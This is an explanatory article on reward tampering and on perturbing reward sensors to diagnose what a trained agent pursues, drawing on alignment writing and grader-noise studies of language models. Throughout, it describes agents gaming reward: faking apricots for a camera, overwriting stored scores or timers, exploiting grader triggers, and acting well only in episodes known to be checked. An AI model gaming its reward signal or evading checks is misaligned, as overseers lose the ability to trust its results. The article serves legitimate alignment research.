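# Deliberately perturbing reward sensors during training to tell apart competing goal hypotheses

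## Background: why ordinary training leaves the goal ambiguous

Deliberately perturbing a reward sensor is a proposed technique in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Many AI systems learn from a score, which usually comes from an instrument such as a camera, a person with a button, or a set of automatic tests on a program. A system that scores well may have learned to do the job, or it may have learned to get good readings from the instrument. Both goals produce the same behaviour while the instrument works. Designers would therefore break the instrument under controlled conditions, so that the two goals lead to different behaviour.

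### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training that uses such scores. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it in terms of an agent, a world and the interaction between them. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera picture, and responds with an action, such as moving an arm. One special observation, the reward, is a number that represents how desirable the current state of affairs is. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters. An episode is one run from start to finish.

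Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what reward follows. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients to cure as many as possible. In Thompson's problem, an action was the choice of a treatment and a reward was a cured patient.

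The learning happens in the update. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm of the "policy gradient" family, changes the parameters θ after an action like this:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the policy's probability of taking action a after observation o, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes this action more probable, α is a small step size, and R is the reward. The action becomes a little more likely in similar situations if R = 1, and the policy doesn't change if R = 0. Later algorithms refine the formula, but reward still determines which behaviour they strengthen and by how much.

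### An apricot on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, sets out the running example in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on a site of explanatory articles. Designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a human observer presses a button, which delivers reward, on seeing an apricot there. Suppose that the observer also watches through the camera. Three quantities then matter:

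- E, the intended goal, is the state of the world that the designers want. E = 1 if a real apricot is on the plate, and otherwise E = 0.
- S, the sensor reading, is what the reward sensor reports. The sensor here is the camera together with the observer and the button, so S = 1 when the button goes down.
- R, the recorded reward, is the number that the training program stores and puts into the update.

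(Yudkowsky's own letters differ slightly: S is the agent's whole camera percept, and R is the reward as the agent perceives it.)

Yudkowsky lists four ways the arrangement can fail. The agent can make fake apricots that fool the observer, or gain control of the button. Either one gives S = 1 with no real apricots on the plate. The agent can also change how the button affects the reward it receives, or take over the reward channel outright, and then R no longer follows S. Textbook theory does not cover these last two failures because it places the mechanism that provides reward outside the agent's environment, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. For a general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the reward values is part of the environment.

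E and S have already diverged in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which human supervisors rewarded a policy for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and the supervisors rewarded this because it looked like grasping. For a language model that writes code, E is whether the program does what the user wanted, S is the test result, and R is the score in the training log. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program gets S = 1 and R = 1 with E = 0.

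### Why more of the same data does not help

A goal hypothesis is a candidate account of what a trained agent pursues, judged by what it predicts the agent will do. "It pursues E", "it pursues S" and "it pursues R" are three such hypotheses. Consider what each would make of four things the agent might do:

| What the agent does | E | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an apricot on the plate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
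| Leaves the plate empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the plate empty and overwrites the stored score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A weak agent can manage only the top two rows, where the three columns agree. Whichever of E, S and R it pursues, it puts an apricot on the plate. New rooms, new plates and different apricots change nothing as long as the columns go on agreeing. An observer who reasons by Bayes' rule would compare two of the hypotheses like this:

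odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | pursues E) / P(behaviour | pursues S)

If two hypotheses about an agent's goal predict the same behaviour during ordinary training, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however many episodes an observer sees. The observer therefore has no reason to change their view of which hypothesis is more likely, and the goal is not identifiable from the data.

The argument depends on the agent's options as well as its choices. If the agent had known that the photograph was within reach and easier to get than the apricot, fetching the apricot anyway would have counted against S and R.

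The training algorithm cannot distinguish between competing goals any better than an observer can. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) point out in *Norms at a Price* that if two policies produce the same distribution of behaviour on the scored episodes, the training objective gives them the same value, and every update computed from those episodes is the same. This is nearly true by definition, and it holds whether or not the system has anything worth calling a goal. The agent's behaviour outside those episodes then depends on inductive bias, the tendencies that come from the network's architecture, the optimizer and any earlier training.

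Inductive bias can lead training to the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently advances an unintended goal in a new situation. They describe a toy environment that rewarded opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the experimenters reversed the proportion, the policy kept collecting keys, even though most were no longer useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a better-known case, in which an agent learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. In both cases the reward was accurate, but the agent confused two features of the world. A reward sensor adds more possible goals to confuse, because an agent can also pursue the sensor's reading.

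Accurate feedback does not remove the problem either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) compare a question-answering agent that reports what it believes with one that gives whatever answer a human evaluator would mark as true. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so honest agents could still be the usual outcome.

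One of their illustrations happens to involve a sensor fault. An agent answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its score depends on the real weather, which the developers check against a different station, a capable agent will stop repeating the report and infer the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is. An agent whose goal was to repeat the report would keep answering "no wind". Both agents would have given the same answers while the gauge worked.

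In their piece for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is, and an agent whose reward is the number its camera sees. Past rewards fit "the number on the box" and "the number in the camera's view" equally well. The agent can test which hypothesis is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Because the reward still comes from the camera with the paper in place, the result favours the camera hypothesis, and the agent then works to control what the camera sees.

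The formal version is more pessimistic. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealized agent that has to infer from its rewards what its designers want. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". In the notation above, the agent's past rewards always match R, whatever happened to the plate or the camera. The result applies to an agent that reasons about what its rewards mean and plans accordingly. Whether ordinary training produces such agents is disputed.

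### What reward does to an agent

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known argument that training mostly does not make reward the agent's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is first of all what drives updates. In the formula above, R scales a change to the parameters, and nothing requires the policy to represent R, let alone to have it as a goal. Turner was responding to a common reading of the standard textbook, which defines reinforcement learning as learning how to "maximize a numerical reward signal". Many readers have taken this definition as a description of the trained agent's goal.

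Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. The network is presumably processing trash and cans when the update happens, so the update strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash in the can. If the robot later works out that the button causes updates, its training still has never strengthened a plan to press the button, and Turner sees no reason why it should form one.

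Turner argues that selecting for high reward selects just as much for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training selects equally for reaching red things. So even though training selects for agents that get high reward, it need not produce agents that seek reward. This argument weakens the case for E as much as the case for R, and it means that E, S and R are not the only possible hypotheses. For example, "Put something round and orange on the plate" also fits every ordinary episode.

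Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" is useful because it refers only to choices. Such an agent reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward. An observer could let the agent choose between an apricot with no reward recorded and an empty plate with a reward of 1 recorded.

The argument's scope is less clear. Turner limited it to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly, without planning with a learned model of the world. For some other algorithms, theorems guarantee convergence to the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that this guarantee requires the agent to explore far more than any real agent would, including any shortcuts to reward. The pseudonymous writer gwern, quoted in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, objects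 that the argument fails even for policy gradients because of meta-learning, in which training produces a policy that contains its own learning algorithm.

Turner later revised this view in part in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Turner grants that language models learn about reward from their pretraining text, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner now considers reward-optimizing systems more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously. Turner also concedes that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI took an action, since "different motivations can produce identical behavior".

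The comments on that essay show how hard the categories are to apply. One commenter cites a model that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another replies that a timer is an input to the reward function, "akin to a camera". On that view, the model falsified S and did not touch the machinery that computes R, though the same commenter accepts that borderline cases probably exist.

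### Two jobs for a deliberate fault

A sensor fault is a deliberate change that makes S differ from the E it should report. Designers might want one for either of two purposes, which are easy to confuse.

One purpose of introducing sensor faults during training is to teach the agent. The faults create episodes in which E and S differ, and the updates from those episodes shape what the agent comes to pursue. Their effect depends on what R is during the fault. If R follows the faulty sensor, training strengthens whatever satisfied the sensor, as with the piece of paper in front of the magic box. To favour E, the designers need another source of information about the plate and must use it to correct R.

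The other purpose is diagnosis. The designers take an agent that has already learned something, introduce a fault, and watch how the agent behaves. They do this in a test episode whose reward does not update the agent, because an update would change what they are trying to measure. They don't need a correct R for this, but the agent must be able to detect the fault. The apricot agent sees the room through the same camera that the observer uses. If a photograph in front of the lens deceives the agent too, an agent that pursues E will behave just like one that pursues S.

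Success at one of these jobs does not imply success at the other. Faults in training may shift an agent toward E without giving anyone a way to confirm it, and a clean diagnosis may simply show that the agent pursues S. Teaching also carries a risk. Turner advises that if an agent might bump into its reward button early in training, the button should be kept away until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. Unless R is correct throughout, faults in training give the agent the experience this advice is meant to prevent, which is reward with no apricot.

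### Where the idea comes from

Around 2011 and 2012, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard proposed agents that learn a utility function over states of the world instead of treating part of their input as reward, and Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the "delusion box", a device with which an agent feeds itself whatever observations it likes. Taylor et al. (2016) took up this work under the heading "Generalizable Environmental Goals" in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their example, an agent must put food in a room monitored by a camera, a scale and a person with a button. The agent could satisfy all three with a printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick played on the person, and the training data would not distinguish this strategy from providing real food. Taylor et al. doubted that ever more elaborate sensors would hold up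 against highly capable systems. They suggested using the fact that real and fake sandwiches lead to different future observations, for instance once the camera moves.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is the apricot. At first the designers restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions. This keeps some of the other variables at zero, and while they are zero, reward equals E₁. Later the designers widen the range, and the agent can get reward more easily through certain values of the other variables, without producing any apricots. Yudkowsky expects that an agent trained with current methods would learn to produce apricots and then switch to the easier routes. If the problem were solved, the agent would instead use its wider range of actions to get apricots more effectively.

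The page sketches two approaches. The first is to train the agent, in stages, not to tamper with its reward. The second is to identify E₁ as a particular hidden cause of the agent's sense data and point the agent at that cause. Yudkowsky suspects that the first approach might teach the agent to avoid only its own interference. He has more hope that an agent trained the second way would keep producing apricots if somebody else began to interfere with the button. A fault introduced by the designers is interference by somebody else, so the two agents might respond to it differently.

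Yudkowsky wrote of the toy problem that "this has not been tested" and of the anti-tampering approach that it "hasn't actually been tried yet". Both remarks are still in the LessWrong wiki's copy of *Environmental goals*. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the whole proposal, which is to train an agent under restrictions, give it wider options, and check whether it still pursues E.

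*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses agents whose sensors sometimes report the wrong reward, and finds that richer data can sometimes overcome the errors completely. It treats the errors as a hazard rather than a diagnostic tool. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) comes closer to diagnosis. It separates "non-distinguishing" levels of a maze game, where the intended goal and a proxy agree, from "distinguishing" levels, where they differ. It then scores the trained policies by the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese used to be. This score is never used in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this kind of testing on a large scale, with agents from more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments for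 each. The last two studies change the environment between training and testing, but neither perturbs the reward sensor.

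## Kinds of sensor fault and what each one teaches

What a sensor fault can do depends mostly on whether the agent can see or cause it, and on which reward value the training update then uses.

An agent that can neither see nor cause a fault cannot respond to it, so it acts as it would have with a working sensor. An agent that can see the fault may act differently when the sensor is faulty. An agent that can cause the fault has a new way to get reward, and training may reinforce that behavior.

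### Which reward goes into the update

Suppose the designers tape a photograph of an apricot over the camera lens. The observer, who watches through the camera, now presses the button every time, so S = 1 whatever is on the plate. Suppose also that the agent has felt the photograph with its gripper and can tell that the lens is blocked. The designers can then handle the reward in four ways.

The experimenters can record the faulty reading, which makes R = 1 for every action. A plain REINFORCE update then strengthens whatever the agent did. Many newer algorithms first subtract the average reward, which leaves no update because every action earned the same. In both cases, the reward no longer depends on whether the agent fetches an apricot. If fetching one carries any penalty, such as a small one for time, training will favour leaving the plate empty whenever the lens is blocked.

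They can correct the reward with a second check, such as having a person look at the plate. R then equals E, so an apricot earns 1 and an empty plate earns 0, even though the button went down both times. Training now favours the apricot in the episodes where the sensor reading gave no reason to fetch it.

The designers can treat the episode as a test and make no update. An agent that pursues E will still fetch the apricot, while one that pursues S has no reason to, because the reading is already 1. This fault can't separate S from R, since the log still copies the button. To separate them, the designers would need a fault further along, such as a log that stores 0 whatever the button does. An agent that knows about that fault still has a reason to get the button pressed if it pursues S, but not if it pursues R.

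The last option is counterfactual corruption. The agent acts with the sensor in its ordinary state, and the designers then compute what the same behaviour would have earned under a different sensor state. An empty plate that earned 0 would have earned 1 with the photograph over the lens, and a real apricot would have earned 1 either way. The agent has no chance to react to the imagined fault, so the calculation measures how much the reward depended on the sensor but cannot by itself show what the agent pursues.

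Designers can also train on the computed number. If they record what the blocked camera would have shown, the agent gets the same useless reward as in the first case, but with no cue that would let it behave differently when the lens is blocked. Conversely, if the agent held up a photograph itself, designers can compute what an unobstructed camera would have shown and record 0. This works only for interference that their model of the sensor covers. Such a model may be hard to build for physical sensors, but the calculation is often easy for code, because designers can run a stored program against a different set of tests.

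### Random faults leave the ranking of actions unchanged

Now suppose that the fault is in the button's wiring. With probability e the reading comes out reversed, so that a 1 becomes a 0 or a 0 becomes a 1. The agent gets no warning, and nothing it does affects e. Let p be the chance that an action succeeds. A positive reading can come from a success that the wiring reports correctly, with probability (1 − e)p, or from a failure that it reverses, with probability e(1 − p). Together these give:

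expected reading = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as e is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, and an action with a higher chance of success also has a higher expected reading. For example, suppose careful placement succeeds 80% of the time and careless placement 50%. With e = 0.2, their expected readings are 0.68 and 0.50. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, but careful placement still has the higher expected reading. At e = 1/2 every action earns 0.5 on average, and above 1/2 the ranking reverses.

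An agent that pursues E chooses the action with the highest p. An agent that pursues S or R chooses the action with the highest e + (1 − 2e)p, which is the same action. Although E and S now differ in one episode out of five, all three hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the observer's likelihood ratio stays at 1. The average update also favours the same actions as before, only more weakly. So random faults that the agent can neither see nor influence don't help the observer tell the hypotheses apart, and they don't teach the agent to prefer E to S.

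They don't remove an existing exploit either. Strictly, p in the formula is the chance that the working sensor would give a positive reading. If a picture fools the camera 95% of the time, its expected reading with e = 0.2 is 0.77, which is still higher than the 0.68 for a real apricot.

The derivation assumes one reading per episode. If the sensor reports at every step and the agent can make the episode longer, the constant e adds up, and the agent earns a little for each extra step of doing nothing.

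### Learning from noisy rewards

Research on noisy rewards is mostly about recovering the performance lost to noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) shows how to undo random flips when their rates are known. The training program replaces each reading with a corrected value whose average equals the true reward. If the flip probability e is 0.2 in both directions, a reading of 1 becomes 4/3 and a reading of 0 becomes −1/3. A real success then averages 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, and a failure averages 0. The corrected values vary more than the original readings, so learning needs more data. The paper's upper bound on sample count grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is a factor of about 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4.

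One test was CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole and earns +1 for every step, up to 200. At a noise rate of 0.7, a standard algorithm (DQN) scored 17.2 when trained on the noisy rewards and 185.8 when trained on the corrected ones. The low score is expected, because turning 70% of the +1 rewards into −1 makes an average step worth −0.4, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible.

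When the flip rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote over repeated readings for the same state and action. This works only if each state and action has a fixed true reward. Otherwise, as they point out, nobody can distinguish an uncertain reward from a certain one with noise added. The method would also fail with the picture, because a majority vote over readings that are positive 95% of the time would give a true reward of 1, and the occasional 0 would be counted as an error.

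With more than two reward levels, a random fault can change which action is best. Suppose the button gives 0 for an empty plate, 0.6 for a bruised apricot and 1 for a good one. If a fault only turns 45% of the 1s into 0s, a good apricot averages 0.55, less than the bruised one's 0.6. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) handles such faults by training a separate network to predict the distribution of readings for each situation and action. The network's most likely reading then replaces the observed one, which would restore the good apricot's 1 in the example. On four simulated robot tasks with varying amounts and patterns of noise, the method came first or within 5% of first in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best existing method.

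Both methods assume that the error depends only on the true reward, defined as whatever the working sensor would have reported. They can therefore correct for faulty wiring but not for a picture that fools a camera, because by this definition the camera is working correctly.

The same mathematics applies to language models. Their rewards often come from a grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs, for instance by comparing an answer with a key or running a program's tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. They allow the two kinds of error to have different rates. FP is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and FN is the share of right answers that it rejects. The expected reward is then

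FP + J · p, where J = 1 − FP − FN

When the rates are equal, J is the factor 1 − 2e from before. They predict that accuracy improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. When they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems with artificial noise, the direction of change reversed at J = 0, as predicted. They conclude that noise with a positive J affects how fast the model learns, but not the accuracy it eventually reaches.

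That conclusion looks too strong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors and finds that models can tolerate random noise, but unevenly. In one study, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. Without noise it reached 75.85%. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4. In another, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, though part of that loss may come from the training set-up.

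*Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects for noise using flip rates estimated from a small calibration set, and assumes that these rates depend only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction of this type failed when the wrong entries in the answer key came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true rates supplied.

These studies measure how well the trained model does its task, and none was designed to identify the goal it pursues. A model whose goal is right answers would do just as well as one whose goal is high marks from a mostly accurate grader.

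### When the reward is a coin toss

At e = 1/2 the reading carries no information, and the formula predicts that the agent will learn nothing. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever it said. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also led to large gains. A probability of 0 changed nothing, as expected when every answer earns the same reward.

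Random rewards did much less for other model families, and Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Shao and colleagues trace the difference to a habit Qwen2.5-Math already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right more often than those without. Random-reward training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Even without that training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, which supports the idea that the habit accounts for much of the gain from random rewards.

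It is less clear why a coin-toss reward should strengthen any habit, since the average advantage it gives an answer is zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far updates can move an answer's probability, which they argue favours behaviour that is already likely. Without clipping, their runs no longer improved reliably, and some went up or down by chance. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

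There are at least two rival explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates answers that Qwen2.5 had memorised. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence for this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy (how varied its answers are). Gupta and Joshi report that it finds the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal, and that it finds gains in models outside the Qwen family.

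Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, place more emphasis on the starting model. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of general pretraining and one saved shortly after more focused training began, and trained both on identical stored answers with identical coin-toss rewards. When the later version had written the stored answers, accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems rose by an average of 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. Because the problems were synthetic, memorised test answers can't fully explain the gains. The averages are a safer guide than the most striking results, such as a rise from 13.5% to 80%, which are the best of 16 runs. Picking the best run by its accuracy reintroduces information about which answers are right.

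Random sensor faults can change a model's behaviour a great deal without favouring one goal over another. If a model behaves differently after designers introduce a fault during training, they should use a control to check whether rewards assigned by coin toss have the same effect before drawing conclusions about its goals.

### Faults that the agent can cause

A sensor fault can also depend on what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. Averaging does not remove this error, because it occurs every time the robot takes a shower.

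Suppose that in the apricot room, placing an apricot on the plate succeeds 80% of the time, and the camera reports real apricots and empty plates correctly. Showing the camera a picture gives a positive reading 95% of the time but never puts an apricot on the plate.

| Average per episode | Places an apricot | Shows a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, E | 0.80 | 0 |
| Recorded reward, R, with the faulty reading | 0.80 | 0.95 |
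| Recorded reward, R, with a correct second check | 0.80 | 0 |

An agent that pursues E places the apricot, and an agent that pursues S shows the picture. The fault therefore tells the two hypotheses apart in a test episode if the agent knows what both actions do.

The agent learns different behaviour depending on which row of rewards the designers use. Suppose the agent currently tries each action half the time, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average. With the faulty reading, the average is 0.875, so the reward for the picture is 0.075 above average and the reward for the apricot is 0.075 below. Training slowly shifts the agent toward the picture. With the second check, the average is 0.40 and the reward for the apricot is 0.40 above it, so training shifts the agent toward the apricot instead, even though the fault and the agent's current behaviour are the same.

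The picture has to occur to the agent first, since an update can only strengthen something the agent has done. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the closest experimental test of this. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, a task on which accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 90% with a correct grader. They then introduced various errors into the grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Errors that the model could trigger did more damage. In one version, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. (Gupta and Joshi give these figures.)

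When rewarded for "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. When rewarded for "python", it wrote imitation code and put an arbitrary number in the output. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewarding "python" had improved Qwen2.5-Math because that model was good at reasoning in code, so the same fault can help one model and ruin another.

Egashira and colleagues found that two measurements of the model's outputs partly predict the result: how often the trigger already appears, and whether answers that contain it do better or worse than average under a correct grader. Frequent triggers led to collapse when they went with bad answers and to a plateau when they went with good ones. Rare triggers that went with bad answers tended to die out before the model could exploit them. The second measurement resembles counterfactual corruption because it involves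 working out how a different grader would have scored the same behaviour. It forecasts what a fault will teach but doesn't show what the model pursues now.

The grader's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. One grader accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. Another accepted near misses on only one side. The second made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

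Faults that withhold reward also teach the model something, usually a way around the fault. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

Some faults raise the recorded reward but teach the agent almost nothing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to write code using tests that let some wrong programs pass. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems hardly changed. A rise in R during a fault is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to exploit the fault.

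### How much correction is enough

A second check may be impractical to run in every episode. Suppose the designers use it in a random fraction c of episodes, and the agent can't tell which. Showing the picture then earns 0.95(1 − c) on average, while placing the apricot still earns 0.80. Placing the apricot earns more once c exceeds 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%. If the agent can tell which episodes the designers will check, this no longer works, because the agent can place apricots in those and show pictures in the rest.

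Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by alternating the faulty grader with a correct one. Using the correct grader once every 10 training steps was mostly enough to rescue models that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, though, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

The apricot agent can do the same, putting an apricot on the plate and also holding up the picture. If the picture doesn't get in the way, this earns 0.80 in checked episodes and 0.95 in the others, which beats placing the apricot alone for any c below 1. The plate usually has an apricot on it, so the correction has worked in one sense, but training has also strengthened the habit of fooling the camera.

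To remove that habit, the second check has to penalise the picture as well as the empty plate. Arbital's page on environmental goals describes such a signal, Q, which marks a reward as fake. If the designers record 0 whenever Q detects a picture, even with a real apricot on the plate, doing both earns only 0.95(1 − c), and the 16% threshold applies again. This assumes that the agent can't interfere with Q, though it may try to.

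## What interventions can and cannot identify

A sound second check can remove the incentive to fool the camera. Identifying the goal of an agent trained this way is harder, because an agent that pursues the check's approval may behave just like one that pursues the apricot. Causal inference explains what we can learn from a sensor fault beyond what ordinary observation shows, and the theory of inferring rewards from behaviour shows how much doubt about the goal remains afterwards.

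### Setting the sensor by hand

Suppose that the apricot agent makes one attempt, then either stops or tries again. An apricot reaches the plate in 60 of 100 first attempts. The button clicks after those 60, and the agent stops after the same 60. An observer would like to know whether the agent responds to the apricot or to the click. Two causal accounts fit the record:

- The apricot causes the click, and separately causes the agent to stop (S ← E → stop).
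- The apricot causes the click, and the click causes the agent to stop (E → S → stop).

If the agent responds to the apricot, then clicking and stopping occur together only because they share a common cause. The usual remedy for this problem, called confounding, is to hold the common cause fixed, here by comparing attempts with the same E but a different S. A working button never clicks over an empty plate, so the record contains no such attempts, and collecting more of the same data won't produce any.

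The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the alternative. The expression do(S = 1) means that somebody sets S to 1 by hand, whatever would otherwise have determined it. In the causal diagram, this removes every arrow that leads into S and leaves the other arrows alone. It is different from merely observing that S = 1:

P(E = 1 | S = 1) = 1, but P(E = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.6

A click that occurs naturally always means there is an apricot. If the designers instead produce a click after every first attempt, the observer can't learn anything about the plate from it, so the chance of an apricot stays at 60%. The agent's response now separates the two accounts. If it responds to the apricot, it will stop after 60% of first attempts and try again after the rest, whereas if it responds to the click, it will stop after all of them.

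A random wiring error would also produce some false clicks, and these would be informative because the agent can hear the click and look at the plate. The agent could not perceive the random faults in the previous section, so they were uninformative.

An intervention separates only the variables before it in the causal chain from those after it. Pressing the button by hand separates E from S, but R still follows S. A fuller chain might run from the apricot to the camera image, the observer's belief, the button, the wire and the stored number. To separate every neighbouring pair of these six variables, designers need an intervention at each of the five links.

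Using Pearl's operator also means assuming that the intervention directly changes only S, but real faults can directly change other things too. A photograph taped over a lens leaves visible tape, and a person who presses the button by hand may be standing in the room. An agent that keeps working after a false click might be pursuing the apricot, or it might be pursuing clicks that nobody has faked. To tell these goals apart, the designers would need a false click that the agent can't recognise as fake except by looking at the plate.

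### How many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or step. The central object is the set of all reward functions for which the observed behaviour would have been a good choice. If the observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, this set contains every reward function that makes each observed action at least as good as the alternatives.

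This set never has just one member, because it always includes constant rewards, which make every action equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. Some reward functions differ only in their units. Multiplying every reward by two or adding five to each one would not change the agent's choices in any environment, so the difference can be ignored. Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments the observer has watched but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and the ambiguity between E and S is of this kind.

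Potential-based shaping is a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing behaviour. Pick any number Φ for each state, and change the reward for each step like this:

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward that comes one step later. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the apricot moves from a bowl to the gripper and then to the plate. Suppose also that Φ is 0.5 when the apricot is in the gripper and 0 otherwise.

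| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the apricot up from the bowl | 0 | 0.45 |
| Puts it on the plate | 1 | 0.50 |
| Puts it back in the bowl | 0 | −0.50 |

Picking up the apricot and plating it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the old rewards and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 under the new ones. Picking it up and putting it back is worth 0 under both. The new rewards add a bonus when the apricot enters the gripper and cancel it when the apricot leaves, so the agent behaves the same way under both. Someone reading the new rewards might still conclude that the agent values holding apricots for its own sake.

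*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function leave an agent's behaviour the same. It considers two standard models of a noisy agent, which takes every action sometimes and generally favours the better ones. Such an agent's behaviour determines its reward function up to shaping and one further change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same.

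For example, suppose an apricot the agent places lands on the plate 80% of the time and on the floor 20% of the time. Rewards of 1 for the plate and 0 for the floor average 0.8. Rewards of 0.75 for the plate and 1 for the floor also average 0.8 (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1). Agents with these two reward functions would be equally eager to place apricots, although the second would prefer them to land on the floor.

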